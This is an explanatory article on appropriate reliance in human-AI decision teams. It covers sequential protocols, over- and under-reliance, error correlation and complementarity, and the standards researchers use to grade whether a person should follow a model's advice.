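# Appropriate reliance in human-AI teams: when a person and a model should correct each other

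## What does it mean for a person to rely on a model?

Reliance is whether a person adopts an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answer or sets it aside. In what researchers call an AI-advised decision, a model (any trained system that returns an answer) gives a recommendation, and a person gives the final answer. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray next to a program's list of suspected findings, or a student may go through an essay with a chatbot's corrections in the margin. Both the person and the model make mistakes, often on different cases, so each could in principle catch some of the other's. Researchers who study appropriate reliance ask when a person should take the model's answer over their own, and what helps people to tell. The same problem arises in reverse when a person disputes a chatbot's answer and the model has to keep that answer or change it.

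### An example: checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied such decisions at Google DeepMind. Reviewers checked whether 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users were true. The reviewers came from an online pool and were not selected for skill at fact-checking. They read one sentence at a time and rated it as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. For scoring, the researchers counted every rating except "accurate" as inaccurate.

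The reviewer may see a second model's work beside the sentence. This model splits the sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains its reasoning, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could display all or only part of this work, and the reviewer makes the final decision in either case.

Reviewers working alone were right on 75.1% of the sentences on average, and the model alone was right on 87.7%. These figures are unaided accuracies, meaning the share of cases each gets right without seeing the other's answer.

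### Advice first or answer first

Two protocols are common for a decision like this. In a concurrent protocol, the reviewer sees the model's verdict from the start. In a sequential protocol, the reviewer answers alone, sees the verdict, and then answers again.

If a reviewer in the concurrent version marks a sentence as inaccurate and the model's verdict is also "inaccurate", a researcher can't tell from the data whether she adopted the verdict or reached the same view by herself and hardly looked at it. The sequential protocol also records her answer before she sees the verdict. If her final answer is "inaccurate", the advice changed it only if she began with "accurate". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prior prediction in its definition of reliance. With that prediction, a researcher can also calculate how accurate the best possible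 combination of the two parties' information would have been, and compare the actual team's accuracy with it.

The sequential protocol comes from older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" before making a final decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, and gave their prediction and confidence rating again. Most of the field now uses this protocol. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's actual decisions. Of these, 20 used a sequential protocol and 4 used a concurrent one (some used both).

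This method may change the behaviour under study, because it makes people commit to a first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs, with an AI tool that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, while the other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. When the tool flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the flags, equivalent to about 5% of the number on which they had initially disagreed with the tool.

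Answering first did not make the radiologists more discerning, either. On the findings where the researchers expected the least dispute among experts, those who answered first were less accurate than their colleagues when the tool was right (94% against 96%) and more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). They followed the tool less in both cases. With 19 participants, differences this small are uncertain, and the earlier experiments with lay people that Fogliato and colleagues review had mixed results on whether answering first matters. Still, a low rate of switching in a sequential experiment may partly reflect the protocol, and the same people might have followed the model more often if they had seen its answer from the start.

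### Trust is an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research starts from, distinguishes trust from reliance, two words people often use interchangeably. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust, workload, self-confidence and circumstance all influence it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis point to the reverse case, a person who has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway.

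A questionnaire about trust can be a poor guide to what people do, so a researcher studying reliance has to look at the answers people give when they work with a model. Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that measured people's general complacency about automation and then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the complacent people caught 53.4% of its failures and the others caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as something to investigate, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine.

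### The terms for success and failure

Over-reliance means adopting the model's answer when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav down a dead-end lane. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's answer when it is right, as when a driver ignores a suggested detour that would have avoided a traffic jam. RAIR measures how often people switch to a model's right answer, and RSR measures how often they keep a right answer of their own.

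If people avoid both errors often enough, the team can reach complementary performance, meaning it is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Two friends at a pub quiz manage this when one knows sport, the other knows music, and each defers to the other on the right questions. Beating the model is the harder requirement, and for the fact-checkers it means exceeding the model's own accuracy of 87.7%. A reviewer who goes from 75% to 85% with the model's help has improved a great deal but is still less accurate than the model alone.

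Confidence is a stated probability of being right, such as a friend's "I'm 90% sure the shop is open". Jain and colleagues calculated the fact-checking model's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence, throwing out the runs with a faulty format, and finding the most common verdict among the rest. The confidence score is the share of the valid runs that gave this verdict, so if 31 out of 50 valid runs agree, the score is 0.62.

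Calibration is how well such probabilities match the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster has good calibration if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Lee and See use "calibration" differently, for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and later papers on reliance often follow them.

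An explanation is anything given in support of a recommendation, such as highlighted words, a written argument, or a few similar examples. If a mechanic tells a customer that the brakes need replacing and holds up the worn pad, the customer can check that explanation. A fluent account of how brakes wear down is also an explanation, but it would sound much the same if the pads were fine. Experiments have found mixed results on whether explanations from AI models help people rely on the models appropriately.

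### From cockpits to chatbots

Most of these ideas are older than today's AI and come from research on pilots and plant operators. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it.

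They trace disuse largely to false alarms rather than to stubbornness. Designers often cause these false alarms by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off by mistake on 1% of normal flights, and one flight in 10,000 has the fault. Crews will then hear about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A pilot who learns to ignore that alarm will be right nearly every time it sounds, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

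Lee and See adopted the terms misuse and disuse and illustrated them with cases. In one case of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In another, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See wanted people's trust to closely match a system's capability, rather than simply to be higher or lower. Trust should therefore differ between a system's functions and change from moment to moment as conditions change.

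The two opposite failures have since also become known as automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. In one cockpit experiment, a false automated alert told pilots to shut down an engine. Every pilot who received it did so, yet the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would never shut down an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce the power to idle. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred their own forecasts to the algorithm's, although their own were less accurate.

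*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that both failures also occur when people take advice from other people, as they discount good suggestions and rely too much on bad ones. A general push towards more or less reliance reduces one failure but increases the other. This happened on a small scale with Fogliato's radiologists, who accepted fewer of the tool's errors when they answered first, but also fewer of its correct findings.

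### "Follow the model when it is right"

By the usual standard in this research, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, people should adopt a model's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. Experimenters can score people this way because they have an answer key, which a reviewer deciding about the next sentence lacks. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) therefore objects to grading a decision by how the model's answer turned out, since the person could not know that in advance.

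The standard gives the reviewer little guidance, as the fact-checking figures show. At 87.7% accuracy, the model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. If the reviewer always follows it, she adopts all of its errors and adds nothing. If she follows it only when she already agrees, her own errors remain. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, but she can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

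The confidence score gives a reviewer limited help in finding the model's errors. Jain and colleagues found 280 sentences with a score of 0.62 or lower. The model was right on 60.5% of them, far below its usual accuracy, but a reviewer who reversed all 280 verdicts would still correct only about 111 errors and spoil about 169 right answers. The other 125 or so errors were among sentences with higher scores, where she had less reason to check.

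## How much can two equally accurate partners gain from correcting each other?

The fact-checking model at Google DeepMind was right far more often than its reviewers. Suppose instead that a person and a model are each right on 80 cases out of 100. They may gain a great deal from correcting each other, or almost nothing. The possible gain depends on which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many.

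### Four kinds of case

Given an answer key and both parties' unaided answers, a researcher can sort every case into one of four groups: both are right, only the person is right (human-only cases, h), only the model is right (model-only cases, m), or both are wrong. The person could correct the model in human-only cases, and the model could correct the person in model-only cases.

The parties' errors are independent if the model is equally likely to be right whether the person is right or wrong. In that case, a model with 80% accuracy is right on 64 of the 80 cases the person gets right and on 16 of the 20 she gets wrong.

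| Independent errors | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 64 | 16 (h) |
| Person wrong | 16 (m) | 4 |

More often, some cases are hard for everyone. If the person and the model stumble mostly over the same ones, the cells might look like this:

| Overlapping errors | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 76 | 4 (h) |
| Person wrong | 4 (m) | 16 |

Each party is still right on 80 cases. Oracle accuracy is the accuracy of a hypothetical chooser who picks the right answer whenever either party has it, and so fails only where both are wrong. It is 96% with the independent errors and 84% with the overlapping ones.

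Error overlap is how far the two parties fail on the same cases, and researchers often give it as a correlation. To compute it, take the share of cases that both get wrong and subtract the share expected from independent errors, which is the product of the two error rates. Then divide by √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates. Here both rates are 0.2, so the expected share is 0.04 and the divisor is 0.16:

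- Independent errors: (0.04 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0
- Overlapping errors: (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75

A correlation of 1 means that both fail on the same 20 cases. For two parties with 80% accuracy, the lowest possible correlation is −0.25, which occurs when they never fail together, so oracle accuracy is 100%. Real values can lie well inside this range. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured 12.7% for h, 15.5% for m and an error correlation of 0.41 on a set of safety-related tasks.

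If both parties have accuracy p and their errors have correlation r, then h and m both equal p(1 − p)(1 − r). The possible gain falls linearly as r rises, and it also falls as p rises above one half. If errors are independent, two partners who are each right half the time could each correct the other on 25 cases in 100, while two who are each right 95% of the time could do so on fewer than 5.

### The most that a perfect chooser can gain

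A perfect chooser beats the more accurate party by the smaller of h and m. The model's accuracy is the "both right" share plus m, and the person's is the same share plus h. The chooser's accuracy is that share plus both h and m, so she beats the model by h and the person by m. If the model is more accurate than the person, m is larger than h, so her gain over the model, h, is the smaller of the two. If the person is more accurate, the same reasoning gives m.

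Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give an example with 25 cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. Only the person is right in 8 cases, and only the AI is right in 10. A team that always chose the correct answer when either partner had it would make 5 errors, 8 fewer than the AI alone.

A real chooser has to decide whom to believe each time the two parties disagree. In the first table above, they disagree on 32 cases. A chooser who tosses a coin will be right on about 16 of these and end up at 80%, no better than either party alone. If she is right on about three quarters of the disagreements, she reaches 88%. In the second table, the same skill would get her only to 82%, because there are just 8 disagreements to settle. Researchers use the term "routing" for a rule that makes this choice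 case by case.

A team can exceed oracle accuracy, because two partners who are both wrong sometimes reach the right answer together. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. If the radiologist can see which region of the scan led to the AI's output, and combines that with the patient's history, she may correctly conclude that the tumour is benign. They call such gains "collaborative" potential, and those available to a perfect chooser "inherent" potential. Collaboration can also introduce errors. In a continuation of their 25-case example, the team corrects 3 of the AI's 8 correctable errors and solves 3 of the 5 cases that both partners had got wrong, but gets 2 wrong that the AI had right, leaving 9 errors in total.

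The collaborative part of the gain is especially hard to get on a yes-or-no question. If both partners are wrong, they have given the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

### Combining people with image classifiers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much one can gain from two parties' answers and confidence when the correct answer to the case at hand is unknown. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of thing, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each with four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. 145 people gave 28,997 classifications, each with low, medium or high confidence. Five neural networks (programs that learn from examples) classified the same images and gave a probability for each of the 16 labels. The researchers trained each network on the noisy images to four different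 degrees, so some versions were worse than people and some were better.

Nobody in this study saw anyone else's answer. The pairs exist only in the calculation, so the results concern what the answers contain, not how people react to advice.

The calculation uses a statistical model of how the person and the network produce their answers. For every image, each of them has a hidden score for how well each label fits. The true label scores higher on average, but the scores also contain random noise. The person's noise may be correlated with the network's, and ρ (rho) measures that correlation. The network's probabilities are calculated directly from its scores. The person picks one label, usually one with a high score, and her confidence rating also depends on that score. Steyvers and colleagues fitted this statistical model to images with known labels. For each remaining image, they then used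 the person's label and confidence and the network's probabilities to infer the most probable true label.

They estimated ρ at about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. These values describe the hidden scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the error correlations above. The differences are easy to see in individual images. At least four of the five networks got some pictures right that at most one of the six people recognised. On other pictures, all six people were right with high confidence while at most one network was.

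Confidence contributed a good deal to the accuracy of mixed pairs. At the lowest level of noise, they reached 93.3% accuracy when the calculation used both parties' confidence and corrected for labels that each tended to confuse, compared with 89.5% when it used only their answers. At the highest level of noise, the figures were 74.8% and 63.6%.

Steyvers and colleagues then derived the condition under which a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their model this is a stricter test than complementary performance, because a second opinion of the same kind also helps. Let d be the strength of one party's signal, meaning how far the true label's score stands above the others on average, in units of the noise. Each pair has a combined strength S, and a higher S always means a more accurate pair. For two parties of the same kind,

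S = d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

and for a person with strength d₁ and a network with strength d₂,

S = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)).

The mixed pair does best if its S is larger than that of two people and that of two networks. When the person and the network are equally accurate, d₁ equals d₂ and the longer formula reduces to the shorter one. The pair with the lowest correlation then does best, whether its members are people or networks. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, S is 1.23d for a mixed pair (correlation 0.33), 1.11d for two people (0.62) and 1.08d for two networks (0.71).

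A gap in accuracy reduces this advantage. With the same correlations and 16 labels, the formulas imply that a network with 80% accuracy gains more from a person than from a second network only if the person is right on more than about 57% of images. A person with 80% accuracy gains more from a network than from another person only if the network's accuracy exceeds about 63%. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, the 57% limit would fall to about 29%. After 320 comparisons on real data, Steyvers and colleagues concluded that the partners need to perform at similar levels, and they called the range in which mixed pairs win relatively narrow. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a network with low accuracy, did not always beat pairing two people.

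A network that is somewhat less accurate than a person may still improve her answers more than a second, more accurate person would, because it gets different images wrong. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* has since extended the method to language models, which are programs trained on text, by using a measure of the language model's uncertainty in place of the image network's probabilities.

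### When nobody knows how good the model is

Steyvers and colleagues could estimate each party's quality from thousands of images with known labels. Someone who asks a model a new kind of question has no such record. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a forecaster in this position. She knows how reliable her own forecasts are and how the model's forecasts tend to vary with hers, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. She is willing to assume only some minimum for that.

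The forecaster could adjust her forecast slightly in the direction of the part of the model's forecast that she could not have predicted from her own. Byun and Wilder prove that if the two parties' errors have zero or negative correlation, some adjustment of this kind will improve her forecasts on average, as long as the model's covariance with the truth is above an assumed minimum. If the errors are positively correlated, such an adjustment exists only if their covariance (their correlation before scaling) is smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise. A forecaster with little noise in her judgement therefore needs a much better model, or errors that overlap much less with the model's, to be sure of gaining anything.

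Byun and Wilder then compared people's and language models' errors on real forecasts and social-science questions, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it, so prompting alone may not be enough to create a complementary partner.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a related result for a person who uses a model's advice imperfectly. If the model is too strong, it does better alone than with her, because she makes mistakes in using its advice. When their information overlaps heavily, advice from a model that is too weak does her more harm than good. The team can beat both the person and the model only when the model's strength is between these limits, and the range narrows as the overlap grows.

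### Where different errors come from

Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why a person and a model make different errors. One may have information that the other lacks (information asymmetry). For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while a program may have only the scan, and a car's laser sensors can pick up things that the driver can't see. Or they may have the same information but differ in their ability to process it (capability asymmetry). People can learn a task from a few examples and draw on a lifetime of experience of the physical and social world. A model may need vast amounts of training data, but it can detect small variations that people miss.

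A separate experiment tested each source. In the first, 101 people estimated the price of each of 15 houses, saw a model's estimate, and then gave a final estimate. The model used the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had only this information, and others also saw a photograph of the house.

| Average error in dollars | Without photograph | With photograph |
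|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 251,282 | 200,510 |
| Model alone | 163,080 | 163,080 |
| Person with model | 160,095 | 148,009 |

Only the people with photographs beat the model by a statistically significant margin. The inherent potential is the reduction in error available to someone who always picks the better of the two estimates. The photograph raised it from $42,995 to $61,970. Participants with photographs also captured more of this potential, 45% against 34% for those without. One plausible reason is that a person who has seen a run-down house knows what the model has missed, and so has a reason to depart from its estimate for that house.

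The second experiment changed the model's abilities but kept its accuracy constant, so it is the closest real counterpart to the two tables at the start. Hemmer and colleagues trained two networks on the noisy images from Steyvers and colleagues. The ordinary network learned only from the correct labels. The complementary network was also given people's classifications during training, to push it towards getting right the images that people find hard. Both networks got 4 of the 15 images that participants saw wrong (26.7%), but not the same ones, and people working alone were wrong on about 30%. People were right on only about 1 of the ordinary network's 4 errors (h was 6.4%), but on nearly all of the complementary network's errors (24.8%).

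The two networks were identical in accuracy, but the 144 participants made far better use of the complementary one. Their error rate was 14.6% with its help and 24.7% with the ordinary network's. They captured 89% of the inherent potential with the complementary network, compared with 58% with the ordinary one. They also lost more of the complementary network's right answers, for a net loss of 9.9 percentage points compared with 1.8.

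The researchers chose the 15 images so that the two networks would be equally accurate on them but make different errors. On the full set of test images, the complementary network had an error rate of 33.8%, against 26.7% for the ordinary one. Training a network to differ from people made it less accurate, and an organisation that did the same would have to weigh this loss against the gain from teamwork.

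### Which differences will last as models improve

A more accurate model leaves less to correct, since h can never exceed the model's error rate. If the person stays at 80% accuracy and the model rises from 80% to 95%, the number of cases she could correct falls from 16 in 100 to 4, even if their errors remain independent.

Differences in information are the most likely to last because they don't depend on how capable the model is. They last as long as the person sees or hears something that never reaches the model, but that can change quickly. A model that reads images could be given the photograph of the house, and the participants would then lose their advantage.

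It is less clear how much partners can gain from differences in ability. Several recent comparisons have found that models make mistakes similar to people's on reasoning tasks. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They took programs that solve the puzzles correctly and had a language model edit a few lines at a time, keeping the edits that reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they considered, for both people and machines. Both tended to adopt a rule that was too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle the right rule was to select the least common object, but one person's answer matched a program that selected the rightmost object, which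 worked for the first two examples but not the third. The extent of such errors among the machines depended on how much reasoning effort they used.

Two parties can make the same kind of mistake on different puzzles, so this resemblance doesn't establish that h is small. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people and language models answer individual everyday reasoning problems similarly, even between questions that differ by a single word. Together with the forecasting errors that Byun and Wilder measured, this suggests that people can't count on their common sense to catch a language model's common-sense mistakes.

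On other tasks the errors still differ. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared people and models at recalling strings of digits. When models failed, 87% of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's, and models often reproduced the whole string with just one or two digits wrong in the middle. Even on the same trial, people and models often made different errors. Such a trial counts as "both wrong" in the four-cell table, but because the answers disagree, the team can at least tell that something is wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined the marking of pupils' short answers. The questions on which human markers disagreed were not reliably the ones that were hard for models. Human disagreement came from ambiguous questions and vague marking rules, whereas models often had trouble with children's spelling and small changes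 in the prompt. Developers can work on these model weaknesses, so they may be among the first differences to disappear.

For now, a second model looks like a weak substitute for a person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models, mostly to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found still closer agreement, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.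 At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. In the safety-related tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, where human answers were available for comparison, the error correlation was 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between a person and a model.

Kim and colleagues compared models with each other, so their trend doesn't show whether models are also becoming more similar to people. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that current accounts of complementarity do not specify when it should persist as the data change and people revise how they judge. Researchers can measure complementarity only after the decisions are made. A hospital that measures h for one version of a model will need to measure it again after an upgrade, even if the new version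 is equally accurate.

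## When is it appropriate to follow the other party?

A doctor has to decide whether to follow a model before anyone knows the right diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how to judge her decision. They may ask whether the answer she adopted was right, whether she followed the party more likely to be right, or how much accuracy she lost compared with an ideal chooser with the same information.

These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same loan application. Suppose that a loan officer and a model predict, in a sequential protocol, whether applicants will repay, with results that match the first four-cell table. Out of 100 applicants, both predict correctly for 64, only the officer does for 16 (h), and only the model does for 16 (m), so each is right for 80. Suppose also that the bank eventually learns who would have repaid, although a real bank learns this only about the people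 it lends to.

### Grading by outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* calls the usual standard, "follow the model when it is right", outcome-graded reliance and offers a counterexample. Two loan applicants have identical files, and the model predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By this standard, an officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on the model for the applicant who repaid and over-relied on it for the other. Because the files were identical, any rule she applied to them would have treated both applicants alike and been wrong about one.

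The example works because repayment depends partly on things no file contains, such as whether the applicant later loses a job. The objection is weaker for questions about a sum or a date of birth, since two identical questions of that kind have the same answer.

Luck tends to even out over many cases, so experimenters can still use outcome grades to compare groups of people who answered the same questions. But good grades don't guarantee an accurate team. *In Search of Verifiability* imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Their model is right only 10% of the time, but both of them can always tell when it is. They accept its right answers and otherwise use their own, which gives

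- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both score almost perfectly when their reliance is graded by outcome. Under that grading, rejecting a wrong answer counts as appropriate even if the person then gives a different wrong answer, as Blake often does.

Outcome grades can also suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working with it accepts 8 of its 10 errors and rejects 7 of its right answers. The team makes 15 errors, 8 from over-reliance and 7 from under-reliance. The team would have made only 10 errors if the person had always followed the model, but a researcher who saw that over-reliance caused more of the errors might conclude that the person should follow it less.

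### Grading by strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* recommends strategy-graded reliance instead. Following the model is appropriate if the model is more likely to be right than the person, and inappropriate otherwise. Under this standard, the officer should treat the two identical applicants alike, and a sound decision doesn't count as over-reliance just because an applicant later defaults. The case for this standard is clearest when one party is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, the person should take the model's answer when unsure, although it will occasionally be wrong.

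Whether it is appropriate to follow the other party depends on what information the person may use to estimate these chances. If the officer has only the two parties' past records, she has no reason to prefer either party, because both are right 80% of the time. Even when one party has a better record, the record alone only justifies following that party every time, so the team can't be more accurate than that party.

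The officer can do better if she also considers the type of application when deciding whether to follow the model. Suppose 16 of her 32 disagreements with the model concern salaried applicants, and the model is right in 12 of them. The other 16 concern self-employed applicants, and she is right in 12 of those. If she follows the model on salaried applicants and her own judgement on the self-employed, she will settle 24 of the 32 disagreements correctly, and the team's accuracy will be 88%.

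The model's answer can also help a person decide whether to follow it. If a model is rarely wrong when it predicts a default, a loan officer can accept those predictions and look closely only at the applicants it predicts will repay. An explanation might help her further, but *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help unless they let her check the answer.

The same decision can therefore be appropriate for one officer and inappropriate for another. An officer who has seen the figures for salaried and self-employed applicants has reason to distrust the model about a self-employed applicant, but a colleague who has never seen them doesn't. If the bank had the figures and didn't share them, the loss of accuracy is the bank's fault, not the officer's.

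*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which they can't. If all of a model's errors are random, a person should follow all of its advice if it is more accurate than she is on average, and none of it if it is less accurate.

Strategy grading still leaves it unclear whose estimate of each party's chance of being right counts. An officer who overrates her own judgement and acts on that belief follows the strategy as she understands it, but makes the team less accurate. The standard also treats every choice of the weaker party as equally inappropriate, whether the chances are 51% against 49% or 99% against 50%, although the second choice lowers expected accuracy far more.

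### Comparing people with an ideal chooser

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* deals with both problems by comparing people with an imaginary rational chooser. This chooser sees the case and both parties' answers, and knows how often each party is right on similar cases. She picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected score, and can't suggest a third.

A person's reliance level, γ (gamma), is the probability that she adopts the model's answer when the two parties disagree:

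γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | the parties disagree)

Cases where the person and the model agree don't count toward the reliance level, because there is nothing to choose between. The appropriate level is the rational chooser's. A person over-relies if her level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

To find out what a person's mistakes cost, a researcher needs four scores. In the loan example, the score is simply accuracy.

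- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. Here it is 80%.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the rational chooser's score. If salary or self-employment is the only useful difference between applicants, it is 88%.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score the rational chooser could get if she had to follow the model as often as the real person does.
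- The behavioural performance, B, is the real person's score.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that choosing case by case can add, which is 8 percentage points here. The person's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two losses, each expressed as a share of Δ:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

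Suppose the officer adopts the model's answer in 24 of the 32 disagreements, so γ is 75%. The rational chooser would adopt it in 16, so the officer over-relies. She follows the model on 14 of the 16 salaried applicants and 10 of the 16 self-employed ones, and within each group she can't tell when it is right. On average, she settles 11 of the salaried disagreements and 7 of the self-employed ones correctly, which brings the team to 82%. A rational chooser who also had to follow the model 24 times would follow it on all 16 salaried applicants and 8 of the self-employed ones, settling 20 disagreements correctly on average and bringing the team to 84%. The officer's reliance loss is (88 − 84) / 8 = 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (84 − 82) / 8 = 0.25. The team achieves the remaining quarter of the possible gain.

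A colleague who tosses a coin whenever he disagrees with the model will follow it half the time. This is the appropriate level, so his reliance loss is zero, but his discrimination loss is 1 because he captures none of the possible gain. He needs to learn that the model does better with salaried applicants, and telling him to trust it more or less would not help.

Neither officer does worse than the rational chooser on the two applicants with identical files, because she too would have treated them alike and been unavoidably wrong about one of them.

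The benchmark is harder to calculate for real cases. If every case is a different piece of text, a researcher can't observe how often each party is right about identical cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* therefore puts bounds on R. For the lower bound, the researcher groups similar cases and finds the better party in each group, then uses separate data to check that the grouping isn't too fine. For the upper bound, she treats the answers in her data as the whole truth about such cases. When every case is unique, the rational chooser then knows every correct answer, so the upper bound on R is oracle accuracy.

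In the loan example, the upper bound would raise R from 88% to 96%. The first officer's reliance loss would still be 0.5, but her discrimination loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.375. The extra loss includes errors that nobody could have foreseen. *In Search of Verifiability* finds the same fault in outcome grading. The framework's main reanalyses of earlier experiments use the upper bound, with the grouping method as a check.

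One of the reanalysed experiments is Lai and Tan's from 2019, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that R was only slightly above R₀. Even a rational chooser would have gained little from the participants' judgements, so the experiment had little chance of producing complementary performance. The experiment also shows a weakness in the two formulas. Both divide by Δ, so a trivial drop in accuracy can look like a huge loss when Δ is close to zero, and the losses are undefined when Δ is zero.

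The split is more informative when the person and the model are closer in accuracy. For example, in a reanalysis of an experiment that used law-school admission questions, discrimination accounted for far more of the loss than the overall rate of reliance.

### Counting useful and harmful switches

Schemmer and colleagues propose a simpler measure, which needs only the answer key and people's answers before and after advice. They calculate two shares:

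- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = model-only cases in which the person ends with the right answer / all model-only cases
- RSR (relative self-reliance) = human-only cases in which the person ends with the right answer / all human-only cases

A person who switches to the model's answer whenever she should, and only then, has a relative AI reliance (RAIR) and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 1. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, since nobody can spot random errors.

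Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the model initially gave the same answer, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whom she relied on. If both were initially wrong and she ends up right, they regard this as collaboration rather than reliance.

Leaving these cases in can make a person look attentive when she isn't. For example, a loan officer who never reads the model's predictions might give the same answer as the model in 64 of the 80 cases where the model is right and a different answer in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong. She would appear to accept 80% of good advice and reject 80% of bad advice. Her RAIR of 0 and RSR of 1 would correctly show that she never changed her answer.

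A formula for the team's accuracy follows from these definitions. The team is right where both parties were right at the start, plus the human-only cases that the person keeps and the model-only cases that she picks up:

team accuracy = both right + h × RSR + m × RAIR

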